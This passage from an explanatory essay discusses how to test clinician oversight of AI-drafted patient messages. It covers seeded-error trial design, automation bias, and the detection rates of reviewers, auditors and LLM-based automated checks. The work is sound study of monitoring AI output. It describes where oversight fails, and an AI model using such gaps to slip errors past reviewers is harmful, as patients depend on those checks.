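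The formula also requires the errors to be independent, but results from the same reviewer are correlated because a careful doctor will catch many errors and a hurried one few. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If *r* is 0.1 (an assumed value) and each reviewer sees 20 errors, the test needs 1,117 errors and 56 reviewers. If each sees only five, it needs 539 errors and 108 reviewers. Recruiting more clinicians for less time each is therefore more efficient.

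How often the errors appear matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent and very experienced readers' from 82 to 46 percent. Few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how radiologists would behave with a more accurate one, which they might trust more and check less.

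A realistic test would make errors rare, but that takes more review time. If one draft in 20 is faulty, 385 seeded errors require 7,700 drafts, or 64 hours of review at 30 seconds each. If one in 100 is faulty, they require 38,500 drafts and 321 hours. A sensible compromise might be to give most reviewers drafts with a high error rate and a smaller group drafts with a low one, to see whether the detection rate falls when errors are rare. If anyone plants errors in live work, the software must stop the faulty messages from reaching patients, even if a clinician approves them.

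The test also needs the comparison that the clinical studies lacked, between people who read the original drafts and people who read the approved versions. A trial registered with ISRCTN shows that this sort of comparison is practical. It randomly assigned members of the public to summaries of medical evidence written either by people or with the help of AI, to find out whether the AI-assisted ones did at least about as well. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), who studied AI-assisted summaries of this kind, found them largely indistinguishable from human ones. Checks before the trial had found and corrected numerical errors, and they conclude that human oversight is necessary. But a trial of corrected summaries can't show how the errors would have affected readers. Measuring that would take a third group who read the uncorrected text.

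**Trials should record message length and review time.** Otherwise a rule could appear to work because the clinicians in the trial had five minutes per message, when those in practice will have 30 seconds. Researchers could also test simple ways to help reviewers catch more problems in the same time. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, by the software company Atlassian, describes giving 903 office workers a proposal with two fundamental flaws. Reviewers were less likely to spot the flaws if AI had polished the writing, but labeling the polished version "Early Draft" almost entirely removed the effect. The label might stop working once people see it on every message, so a trial should give each reviewer more than one document.

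**A health system should decide in advance what results would end the rule.** For example, it could agree to keep universal sign-off only if reviewers stop at least half of the serious seeded errors and the share of patients who know the right next step doesn't fall. If reviewers stop fewer than half, the system would restrict sign-off to risky messages or replace it. These thresholds are invented and others could be reasonable, but the system has to choose its own before seeing the results. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and that in hindsight anyone can justify an oversight scheme as the best possible option.

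### Alternatives to approving every item

Approving every message gives the tightest control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The alternatives are human review before the first message goes out, after some have been sent, or only for messages that seem dangerous.

A committee can approve the drafting system once, together with its instructions and standard wording. Green favors this kind of institutional approval, which makes testing affordable by spreading the cost over every message the system writes. The committee would be something like an ethics board, with the same temptations. It would repeat the boards' mistake if it mainly read the vendor's documents, so it should have to see results from seeded errors and real readers. Its approval would also go out of date when the vendor changed the model. Langer and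 colleagues leave open whether to repeat tests after each update. Work by Gleason and colleagues suggests that a hospital could at least rerun a fixed set of old messages cheaply. No trial yet shows that approving systems protects patients better than approving messages.

Sampling after release suits errors that recur and that a follow-up message can correct. Gaube and colleagues include it in what they call systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then change or retrain the system. If 1 percent of all messages contain a certain error, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. If the auditor recognizes the error only a third of the time, the chance of finding one falls to 63 percent, so auditors need more time and better access to records than the original reviewers had. If the error occurs in one message out of 1,000,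 the sample has only a 26 percent chance of including an example, so sampling is a poor defense against rare disasters. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but no measurements, so the case for sampling over item-by-item approval still rests on calculations like these.

Automated checks can cover every message before it goes out. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model look for errors in 1,570 AI drafts at Stanford. In the better version of their system, the model also saw up to five similar messages from the past with the replies that clinicians had sent. It flagged 307 drafts. A physician then checked 100 of the messages independently and recorded specific errors from a list of 59 types. The system found 59 of the physician's 102 errors, or 58 percent, but also raised 75 false alarms.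 (If it noticed a problem and gave it the wrong label, that counted as both a miss and a false alarm.)

This is higher than the one third that Biro's physicians caught, but the figures aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 messages so that the automated check had flagged about half of them, although it flagged only a fifth of messages overall. This underrepresented errors in unflagged messages, so the true detection rate is probably lower than 58 percent. The messages date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer models should do better, as GPT-5 did when it caught every invented case in the test of legal briefs. False alarms may be the harder problem, because clinicians learn to dismiss warnings when most of them are wrong.

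Finally, a clinic could review only high-risk messages. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a similar policy in a fact-checking experiment. The best policy let AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing up the cases. People also gave the AI too little weight in some cases, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Reviewers can therefore overrule good answers as well as accept bad ones.

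With selective review, the 83 hours needed to spend 30 seconds on each of 10,000 messages would allow five minutes on each of 1,000, which is enough to open the patient's record. Choosing the right 1,000 is difficult. A fact-check usually has a definite answer, and the AI's confidence is some indication of whether it has found it. But a model that mistakes a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug may do so with high confidence, and its draft will look routine. The clinic should therefore select messages by what the patient wrote, such as mentions of new symptoms, a young child or a change of medicine, and not by the model's confidence alone. It should also have someone read a random sample of the messages it classed as low-risk, because the worst mistakes might be among them.
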